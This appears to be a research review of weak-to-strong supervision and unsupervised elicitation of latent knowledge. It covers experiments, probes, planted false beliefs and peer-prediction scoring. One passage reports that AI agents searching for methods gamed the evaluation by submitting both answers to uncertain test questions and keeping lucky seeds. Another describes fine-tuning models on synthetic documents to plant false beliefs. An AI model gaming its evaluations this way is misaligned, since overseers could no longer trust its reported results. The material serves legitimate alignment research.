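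The post also gives reasons why this might not happen in current experiments. A larger model may not contain an exact copy of a smaller one, just as a computer must be much more powerful than an old games console to imitate it faithfully. The student may also be like someone who learns from a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences, and so cannot learn the typos. The author expects this protection to disappear once the gap between student and supervisor is wide enough.

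To remedy this, the author proposes treating each label as weak evidence and limiting how far all the labels together can shift the model's odds between any two hypotheses. A limit of a factor of 30,000, for example, would let the labels single out one concept among a thousand, but not overcome odds of a million to one against the labeller hypothesis. The limit would be much less useful for a model already trained extensively to predict people, because the labeller hypothesis might start out as likely as the truth. The author does not think the remedy makes superhuman performance any more likely. If weak labels work by drawing out behaviour learned in pretraining, the best human work in the training text is roughly the upper limit on performance, unless the network's own ways of generalising happen to take it further.

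### What to measure

Each account suggests a measurement that PGR does not provide, and each has an assumption that could fail on questions beyond human knowledge.

| Account | What to measure | Assumption that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | How much of the supervisor's known error the student's features can predict | The student's features can express the truth |
| Latent concepts | Whether refinement beats the strong model with no weak supervision | The right concept is in the model, and the labels do not fit a rival better |
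| Coherence | How many bits the model needs for the correct answers, compared with the popular wrong ones | The pretrained model makes the truth easy to describe |
| Bayesian objection | Accuracy on the supervisor's systematic errors as the number of labels grows | The labeller is harder to model than the truth |

Somerstep and colleagues insist on the comparison in the second row. Training on weak labels may make a strong model worse than it was before, even if it still beats its supervisor. PGR would not show this, because its formula leaves out the strong model's score before this training.

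The first, third and fourth measurements need some correct answers, though perhaps not many. Li and Cai show that the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many differences between the students they train remain unresolved. With five supervisors there are at most four such differences, however many features the student has. But the answers must be to the same kinds of question the student will face. For questions beyond human knowledge, experimenters would have to wait until the answers became known.

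## Experiments on questions humans can already answer

Most weak-to-strong experiments avoid that wait by using questions that people have already answered. Some scores are close to perfect, but working out what produced them takes some care.

### The results of 2023

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. One was a set of 22 standard language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they converted to yes-or-no questions. On these benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when their supervisors were far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%.

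In another task, models had to name the best move in a chess position. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any one supervisor it fell as the student grew.

The worst results came from reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. Developers use these predictions as scores in reinforcement learning. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to what people would have to supervise in a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to such models without further work.

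They also tried several remedies, none of which worked everywhere. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped in chess, but made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modelling. The most successful remedy on language tasks was the confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. It replaces each weak label with a blend:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

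Suppose the weak label gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, the student gives it 40%, and α is 0.5. The student's answer rounds to "no", or 0, so the confidence loss sets the target at 35%, which slightly strengthens the student's "no". Ordinary training would pull the student towards 70% and change its answer.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Small students did slightly worse with it. The method relies on the student being right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor, so it would also strengthen the student's confident mistakes.

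The largest models needed little training to do these tasks. On seven of the benchmarks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, and the largest models often did about as well as when they were fine-tuned on correct labels. The researchers suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting even more than it helps fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the right answers easier to find inside the student. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads an answer from a model's internal activity. Probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Yao and colleagues, studying pretraining snapshots, likewise found that students did better when their networks represented concepts more linearly. This supports the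 optimists' view that weak labels can bring out a concept the model already has, although the probe needed correct labels to read the answers.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with eight billion. Every model was nearly perfect on four of the 25 datasets, and the PGR was positive on the other 21. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of those 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at these sizes. EleutherAI's other changes mostly failed, so the group suggested that ordinary weak training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the rest of the gap must come from what the ceiling model learned from its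 correct labels.

### Labels without a supervisor

Internal coherence maximization, the method by which Wen and colleagues train a model on its own labels, removes the supervisor altogether. It looks for labels that are easy to predict from one another and do not contradict one another. It scores a set of labels D as

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

To calculate P(D), the algorithm hides each label in turn, takes the log probability that the model assigns to it given all the others, and adds up the results. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each direction. The weight α usually starts at 50.

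One of the paper's examples has four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Suppose the model labels the statements favouring honesty and correct code as true and the others as false, and can predict each label from the rest with 90% confidence. The score is 50 × 4 × ln(0.9), or about −21. If it instead labels all four as true, the pattern is very simple, so it might predict each label with 95% confidence. Even after subtracting 4 for the two contradictions, the score is about −14, so the absurd labelling scores higher. The researchers found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, and they added a step to repair them.

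1. The algorithm gives random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
2. It picks another question, and the model labels it in light of the labels so far. The question may already have a label, which allows the algorithm to undo early mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm tries every consistent way of labelling the two questions and chooses the one with the highest score.
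4. If the total score has risen, the algorithm keeps the change. If the score has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks. A change that costs 2 points has an 82% chance of surviving at first and a 37% chance once T has fallen to 2. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search avoid getting stuck.
5. After labelling the whole set, the algorithm fine-tunes the model on the result.

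The trained models did almost as well as models trained on correct labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with proposed solutions to check, they reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. On Alpaca, where the model picks the better of two chatbot replies, they reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from individual people.

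Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and treated that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. A coherent set of labels about poetry will follow the model's own idea of a good poem, because nothing in the method conveys the researchers' odd preference, which the model could have learned from a supervisor's labels.

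### Guessing an author's gender

The paper's main evidence about superhuman ability comes from pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The task is to say which post the man wrote. Five paid annotators averaged about 60% accuracy on 100 test pairs. Internal coherence maximization reached about 80%, as did training on correct labels.

This task has one clear advantage over judging chatbot replies, because the answers come from information the bloggers gave about themselves rather than from annotators' opinions. The model was also clearly better than the people it was compared with.

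The model beat five people at guessing bloggers' gender, a skill few people practise, but it is much less clear that it knew something beyond human knowledge. People who write online often reveal their gender, directly or by mentioning a husband or a girlfriend, and a model that reads enough of their writing can learn which topics and phrases go with which gender. The bloggers supplied both the text and the labels. Researchers had already studied the subject statistically, since the dataset comes from a 2006 study of how age and gender affect blogging. The blogs may also have been in the pretraining text.

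Wen and colleagues also tried prompting the model with 48 pairs labelled by the annotators, which failed to bring out its full ability. We can learn little from this failure about whether the model copies human mistakes, because the labels were only 53.8% accurate. If the errors were random, each label carried about 0.004 bits of information, so all 48 carried about 0.2 bits. Picking one concept out of a thousand, as in the earlier example, would take roughly 2,400 such labels.

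One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the work by Wen and colleagues said a more important test was whether the method still worked when a model knew what people wanted to hear but believed something else. In the participant's view, the method's value for eliciting latent knowledge would depend on the result.

### What random labels can do

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the method mattered. Fabien Roger, a co-author of the original paper, also worked on this one. They first put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. This alone recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples.

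Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the improvement must come from something else in the examples, which also show the model what the questions look like and that it should answer "True" or "False". On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. The gap was larger on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, where the model reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with 16 correct ones.

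A somewhat better method feeds the model's answers from one round into the next round's prompt and removes contradictions. It recovered 83–100% of the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap on these datasets is not a very demanding test.

Part of the gap may also have come from the original prompts ending with a space. Llama models usually treat the space before a word as part of the word, so a prompt that already ends with a space makes a number more likely to come next. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the researchers asked the model directly, and by more when they used random labels. On the author-gender task, they measured about 78% accuracy with correct labels and about 75% for direct questions, compared with about 65% for direct questions in the original paper. They were not sure why the figures differed, but if theirs are right, the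 model had only about three percentage points of hidden ability left to elicit.

They found a more serious problem in TruthfulQA. The method is supposed to enforce only simple logic, such as the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. In practice, the consistency rule grouped answers by their correct labels, which gave the model information about those labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers. The rule requires the model to label all four true or all four false. A model that labels Rome false because it is a capital must then label Saint Petersburg false too, even if it would otherwise have labeled it true.

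Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original results with the published code, although the original team confirmed that the settings were correct. Other researchers reported similar trouble. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the generated labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would again require correct labels.

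These results suggest that the knowledge was very easy to bring out, not that the models lacked it. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their simple methods may fail when a false human belief is both consistent and prominent in the model, and report significantly worse results in more realistic settings.

### The ceiling problem

The match with training on correct labels also depended on the amount of training data. The original experiments used about 2,000 examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, models trained on correct labels became roughly 10 percentage points more accurate. Most of the unsupervised methods they tested did not improve, and some fell almost to chance accuracy. The researchers did not test internal coherence maximization at this scale.

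Wen and colleagues' model started at 48% on GSM8K and reached 77.0% with generated labels and 78.1% with correct labels, so generated labels produced about 96% of the improvement that correct labels did. If a larger set of correct labels had raised the 78.1% to 88.1%, that share would have been about 72%, even though the answers of the model trained on generated labels had not changed.

Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs probably taught the model something new, which would make the higher ceiling the wrong standard for elicitation. But those runs might instead have drawn out knowledge that the smaller ones did not. Donoway and colleagues' measure of the information in the labels could help tell these cases apart.

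Wen and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs of replies, human labels gave better results on average than the model's own. The difference was largest on two difficult test sets, where the reward model trained on human labels reached 66% and most of the others were close to chance. The researchers explain that an unsupervised method cannot exceed what the model already knows. They expect such methods to do better than human labels once models are broadly superhuman, but the experiment would need to test that claim.

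### A search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could write code, train models and share findings with each other. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with four billion. The task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

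Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on the student's own judgement. One, with a PGR of 0.93, works in steps that need no correct labels. It first searches the student's internal activity for a direction along which a claim and its opposite get opposite values. The weak labels help decide which end of the direction means "true". The method then gives more weight to training examples where the weak label and the internal signal agree. Finally, it makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the two replies.

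However, the search for the method did need correct labels. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the PGR of each, which the evaluation system calculated from the correct answers. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the best. Others found the five test questions they were least sure about, submitted both possible answers to each, and saw which answer raised the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. But with unlimited scoring, even a search without gaming would tend to select methods that happened to suit that test.

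The results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not the method itself. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. It depended on the answers the student gave before training, which were much worse in programming.

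The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems and found no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example and uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the labels. On Anthropic's data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences in too simple a way. Either way, the method could correct little unless the strong model could already give a useful answer.

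### Ancient Greek accents

A small public challenge shows that published knowledge can be hard to elicit. Daniel Filan was learning Ancient Greek and noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes in a fill-in-the-blank exercise from an introductory textbook. In *My unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026), he invited people who knew no Greek to get a correct answer from the model. They could give it every Greek textbook but could not use his hints about what was wrong.

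The mistakes were in the accents, which can change with the next word. The word for "Greek" is Ἑλληνικός by itself, but the mark on its last vowel turns the other way in Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος, "Greek word". Opus 4.6 made some of these changes and missed others. Filan had good evidence that the model knew the rules, because it got all these accents right when he translated the passage into English and asked it to translate the English back into Greek.

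Filan received just over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most people asked the model to check its work, or generated many answers and asked it to choose the best. In *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026), Filan writes that these attempts seemed to do worse on average than just giving the model the exercise. He suggests the model may have been answering like an English speaker learning Greek, for whom accents are difficult. That would be a version of the human simulator, though he says he does not know how to test the idea.

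Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after the challenge began, and the model solved the exercise on the first try when Filan let it reason before answering. He guessed that the new model was more capable in general, or that it split Greek text into pieces that made accents easier to handle. A reader compared how the two models split text and found almost no difference for Greek.

Twenty informal attempts at one exercise are weak evidence, and the entrants could only prompt the model, while weak-to-strong experiments train it. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that pretraining leakage makes elicitation easy. It also gives optimists some support, because a better model solved the problem without better supervision. But a person who knew no Greek could not have told that Opus 4.7, rather than Opus 4.6, had the right answer.

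### Why success fits both readings

The table compares these results with the five conditions for a good test.

| Experiment | Answer independent of human judgement | Shared human errors scored separately | Separate evidence of capability | No correct labels used | Answers absent from training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (2023) | On some tasks | No | Partly, from prompting | In training, but not in development | Unlikely |
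| Chess (2023) | Yes | No | No | In training, but not in development | Unknown |
| Reward modelling (2023) | No | No | No | In training, but not in development | Doubtful |
| Coherence on TruthfulQA | Yes | Partly | No | No, the consistency rule leaks them | Unlikely |
| Coherence on author gender | Yes | No | Partly, from prompting | Yes | Doubtful |
| Agents' search on chat replies | No | No | No | No, the agents saw test scores | Unclear |
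| Greek accents | Yes, by the rules of the language | No | Yes, from translation | Yes | No |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong, but it is a weak test of shared human errors because the corrections are widely available and internal coherence maximization uses no human labels that could introduce the errors. Optimists and pessimists would both expect a capable model to do well, the optimists because it represents the truth and the pessimists because it has read the corrections. Both sides would also expect the high scores on language tasks and school mathematics, so those scores are weak evidence for either view.

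The failures are a little more informative, but they do not clearly favour the pessimists either. In chess, PGR fell as students grew. Pessimists predict the same for human supervision, but their reason is that larger models get better at predicting people, and the chess supervisors were small models. On the language tasks, PGR rose as students grew. The poor results in reward modelling could mean that human preferences are hard to elicit, or that the ceiling model learned a lot from its correct labels.

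The author-gender task could support a better experiment. Wen and colleagues collected five human labels for each pair, so they could identify the pairs that most annotators got wrong. Researchers could train a strong model on several thousand human labels and score it only on such pairs, using new posts from bloggers who had never published before. They would first need to show that the model could answer many of these pairs correctly without the human labels. If it kept those answers after training, that would be evidence against the worry about imitation salience. If it switched to the annotators' mistakes, that would be a clear example of weak supervision hiding knowledge that a model had already shown. The experiment would be less informative about leakage, because the model would still have learned how men and women write from text whose writers stated their gender.

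## Experiments where the supervisor's beliefs are wrong

Weak-to-strong experiments rarely give a separate score for questions on which people agree but are wrong, such as the blog posts that most annotators misjudged. These questions distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator because a model that predicts what a typical person would say avoids individual slips, as student P did in the earlier example, but repeats shared mistakes.

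### Copying a small model's mistakes

Burns and colleagues checked whether their students imitated the supervisors. On the chatbot-rating task, students much larger than their supervisors became more accurate and then less accurate, well before they had seen every training example once. They must therefore have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual labels. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, a third of the supervisor's errors.

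Burns and colleagues suggest that larger students copied fewer mistakes, despite having more capacity to fit them, because it is hard to fit a pretrained model to a smaller model's errors with limited data. If so, the students copied fewer mistakes partly because of the kind of mistakes their supervisors made. The researchers tested this by changing the mistakes.

One test used simple classifiers trained on the internal features of a language model that had read science questions. The supervisor had only some of those features and the student had all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the supervisor's mistakes were replaced with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When random mistakes were added to the reproducible ones, the student removed the random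 mistakes and ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor, which is what P would do.

In a more extreme test, each prompt ended with the supervisor's judgment of whether the answer was correct, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, the most successful remedy on these tasks, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though a few tasks still showed real gains.

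Human misconceptions probably lie between these cases. They are common in pretraining text, so a student should find them easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. But the student would still have to work out what a person thinks about a new question, which is harder than reading a verdict in the prompt. Results obtained with a small model's mistakes are therefore weak evidence of how a student would treat human ones.

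### Probes that find someone else's opinion

Removing the supervisor does not remove the problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge in its internal activity without using labels. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activity on each. After subtracting the average effect of the words "yes" and "no", it trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, so as to minimise

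loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. The hope was that few features of a language model other than knowledge would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reduce both terms of the loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest, without tracking which answers are correct. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on what is most prominent in the model's activations.

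Their experiments tested this on film reviews. In the simplest version, they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Probes that had accurately separated positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, and many instead separated the prompts perfectly by the added word. Next, they added a character called Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a random verdict on each review. The unsupervised probes' outputs then matched Alice's verdict, regardless of what the review said.

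A subtler version of the experiment comes closer to a shared misconception, because Alice's view had to be inferred. The task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

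Farquhar and colleagues say they do not know whether the probes in the film-review test tracked Alice's belief or only detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt. The second explanation fits the company test less well, since Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text being classified. The researchers expect more elaborate consistency checks to have the same weakness, because the beliefs of a person or a political group are largely consistent too. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the model did contain the information, and the difficulty was selecting it without those labels.

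### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt, but follow a mistaken rule when the name is Bob. Under Bob's rules, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, a review is favourable if it contains any word from a list of positive ones, and a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high.

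Unlike in most weak-to-strong experiments, the experimenters here know exactly which questions Bob gets wrong and have evidence that the model can do better. They trained linear probes on the model's activity in Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the truth matches what the model is about to output, so a probe could have learned to detect either one, but the two differ on the questions Bob gets wrong.

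Most probes tracked the truth. Each probe's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, probes trained only on Alice's easiest questions were applied to Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79, or about 75% of the gap. Probes on the middle layers did best, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

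These results are somewhat encouraging. Fine-tuning taught the models to repeat Bob's errors without erasing the right answers, and a probe trained only on easy, checkable questions could find many of those answers. But the models were also fine-tuned on Alice's correct labels, which may have made the truth easier to find. A superhuman model trained by mistaken people would get correct labels only on questions easy enough for people to get right. Bob's rules are also cruder than most human misconceptions.

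The unsupervised probes did much worse when Mallen and colleagues used them as intended, training them on all the questions, including Bob's, instead of only on Alice's easy ones. Contrast-consistent search recovered 15% of the gap, down from 54%. A simpler method that looks for the direction along which paired statements differ most recovered 36%, also down from 54%. The extra unlabeled data made these methods less accurate, which removes their main advantage.

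### The professor's opinion

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends these tests to more methods and more natural distractions. Some of the methods, including contrast-consistent search and bootstrapped prompting, use no labels. In bootstrapped prompting, the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. Other methods rely on easy-to-hard generalization. For these, the researchers train a probe on simple, correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then apply it to a harder task.

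The first task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt in which the speaker admitted to being unsure but said that a professor had given a particular answer, which was picked at random from the two solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead gave one solution unusual punctuation, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. The researchers attribute the difference to an endorsement being much more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

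Part of that loss may be reasonable. In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a school problem is nearly always right, so a model that knows little else should give it weight. The failure is harder to justify in the next test, which used statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Every method tracked leaning when the prompt was about leaning, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except one family still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt was about factual correctness. Similarly, most methods labelled online comments by toxicity even when the prompt was about whether they were sexually explicit.

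The researchers also asked what the methods do when there is no right answer. They mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun rights, and measured

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

with both kinds of item counted equally. A good method gives extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions. If the mathematics scores had a variance of 9 and the opinion scores a variance of 1, around the same average, relative confidence would be 90%. If the two had identical distributions, it would be 50%. Every method scored below 60%, including some that were good at the mathematics. According to the researchers' own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

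Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by combining many probes. Even if truth is not the most prominent feature in the model, it may be among the first few hundred, so they combined up to 256 probes, either by vote or by weighting each probe by its accuracy on the easy task. Only combinations built from the directions of greatest variation avoided tracking political leaning, but these did not avoid the toxicity problem. They conclude that combining probes helps in some cases but is not reliable.

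The experiments used no fine-tuning or weak-to-strong method, and the Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered without first reasoning in writing. The results therefore do not settle how a strong student would respond to weak labels. The professor's opinion was also a random remark in the prompt, not a belief that appeared thousands of times in the pretraining data. The tests favored the unsupervised probes in one respect. These probes cannot identify which end of their scale means "true", so the researchers used correct labels to choose.

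### Where to find shared human errors

A more direct test needs real misconceptions or convincing substitutes. TruthfulQA would be poorly suited to this even without the label leakage described earlier, because experts have already corrected its popular errors in print. Results on TruthfulQA also depend on the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes were noticeably more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally.

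Medicine offers errors that experts once shared. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, drew 16,501 questions from systematic reviews and identified 512 on which the medical consensus had changed. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models were only 25% to 54% as accurate when asked what a guideline had recommended in an earlier year as when asked about current guidelines. The two findings are compatible, because a model can repeat an old recommendation without being able to say when it was current. Anyone using these reversals as a test would need to check that the student can state the old consensus, since otherwise it would have nothing to imitate.

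Answers can also mix old and new advice. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the revised guideline in the prompt. One small model recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but applied it fully in only 58.5%. A weak-to-strong test should therefore include a question about the exact point that changed.

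The larger difficulty is showing that the student had the evidence to reach the right answer. Many reversals follow a new trial, and a model trained before the trial could not have learned its result. If it failed to give the new answer, the reason would be missing information rather than imitation of its supervisor. Reviews that overturned a consensus by pooling older trials are more promising test cases, because a model whose training text ended after those trials but before the review would have the evidence without the conclusion. Earlier dissenting papers may still have stated some of these conclusions, so researchers would have to search for them.

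Models trained only on old text extend this idea to bigger errors. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with about seven billion parameters, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions another family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, as well as models for every year from 1999 to 2024. In 1913, most geologists thought the continents had always been where they are, although the matching coastlines and fossils had already been described in print. One could train such a model on labels from people defending the old view, then test whether it ever answers that the continents moved.

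A model trained only on historical text would probably not state the correct conclusion, likely because it is too weak to draw it. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It imitated period style well, but in a passage on photography it wrote that an exposure "must not exceed one second at least". Newer models are about ten times as large but still predict text less well than modern ones. The model with a 1913 cutoff needs about 1.24 bits to encode each byte of text from before its cutoff, compared with 0.86 for a modern Llama model of similar size on text from before its own. The comparison is rough because the texts differ. Researchers also have to check that no later text slipped into the training data. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, describes the usual method, which is to measure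 how much less probability the old model assigns to later events than a modern model does.

A third way to get errors is to plant them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that took a false claim for granted. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the claim influenced its rough estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs.

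Beliefs planted in this way were usually hard to dislodge. Telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles made only a slight difference. Having another model argue against the false claim over four turns also had little effect. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were weaker. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So a single question can't establish what a model believes.

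*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one subject biases its internal activity towards that subject. A probe might therefore separate planted claims from others by detecting recent training rather than falsehood. Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduces the bias but also changes how firmly the model holds the planted belief.

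### Finding the truth against a majority

Economists have long studied how to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply one family of methods, peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then reads another participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant earns

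score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

If the expert's estimated probability of the answer actually given rises from 20% to 40%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69, and no step uses a correct label.

This can reward a correct answer even when most participants are wrong. Suppose 80% of participants repeat a misconception. Suppose also that knowledgeable participants resemble one another, so the expert puts the probability that the next participant will repeat the misconception at only 60% after reading a correct answer, compared with 85% after reading the misconception. A participant who knows the truth then receives an average reward of about 0.10 for reporting it and about −0.08 for repeating the misconception.

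The researchers prove that if all participants share the same background expectations, honest answering is an equilibrium and the best one for every participant. They also prove an approximate version for large, varied groups whose expectations differ. In their experiments, rewards from an expert with 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness that an eight-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning. The method resisted deception better as the capability gap between expert and participants widened.

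But "honest" here means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. If every participant is a human simulator, each one's own answer is the misconception, and the theorem gives it no reason to report anything else. If only one participant knows the truth, the expert learns nothing about the others from reading the true answer, so reporting it earns about zero.

"Surprisingly popular" scoring, a related method for human crowds, also relies on an informed minority. People give their own answer and estimate what share of others will agree. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 90% to say so. The other 40 know that it isn't, but expect 70% to say that it is. On average the crowd predicts 82% for Sydney, but only 60% choose it. "Not Sydney" is therefore more popular than expected, so the method correctly picks it.

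Only models could form an informed minority on a question beyond human knowledge. Researchers could ask several independently trained models both for the answer and for what most people would say. A human simulator would give the same answer to both questions. A model that gave different answers would at least be distinguishing the truth from popular opinion, and the differences would show people which beliefs to check, though not that the model was right.

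### An experiment with invented crops

Planted beliefs allow a test in which a strong model could know something that no document states. Researchers could invent 400 crops and write a program that determines whether each one yields more when planted deep or shallow. They would then generate field logs that list the depth and yield of individual plots, consistent with the program, but include no conclusions. They would also generate gardening columns, textbooks and forum posts that state the popular belief about each crop, which would be right for only some of the crops.

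1. Train a strong model on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text.
2. Check that it has the knowledge. Given the depth of a new plot, it should predict a yield that fits the program. It should also be able to say what gardeners believe. Drop any crop that fails either check.
3. Have people read the popular documents, but not the logs, and label yes-or-no questions about 200 of the crops. Popular belief should be wrong for 40 of these, so that the labels are about 80% accurate.
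4. Fine-tune the strong model on those labels, choosing all settings and the stopping point without correct answers.
5. Test it on the other 200 crops. Popular belief should be wrong for half of them, and the two halves should have separate scores. A student that has only learned to contradict gardeners will fail on the half where they are right.

Running the experiment with four versions of the student would separate the effect of imitation salience from that of pretraining leakage. The table gives the expected result on the crops that people are wrong about.

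| What the student has read | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Right | Right if imitation is the main obstacle, wrong if the lack of published answers is |
| Logs and published correct answers | Right | Right |
| Logs and popular beliefs | Right | Wrong, repeats the belief |
| Logs, popular beliefs and published correct answers | Right | Unclear |

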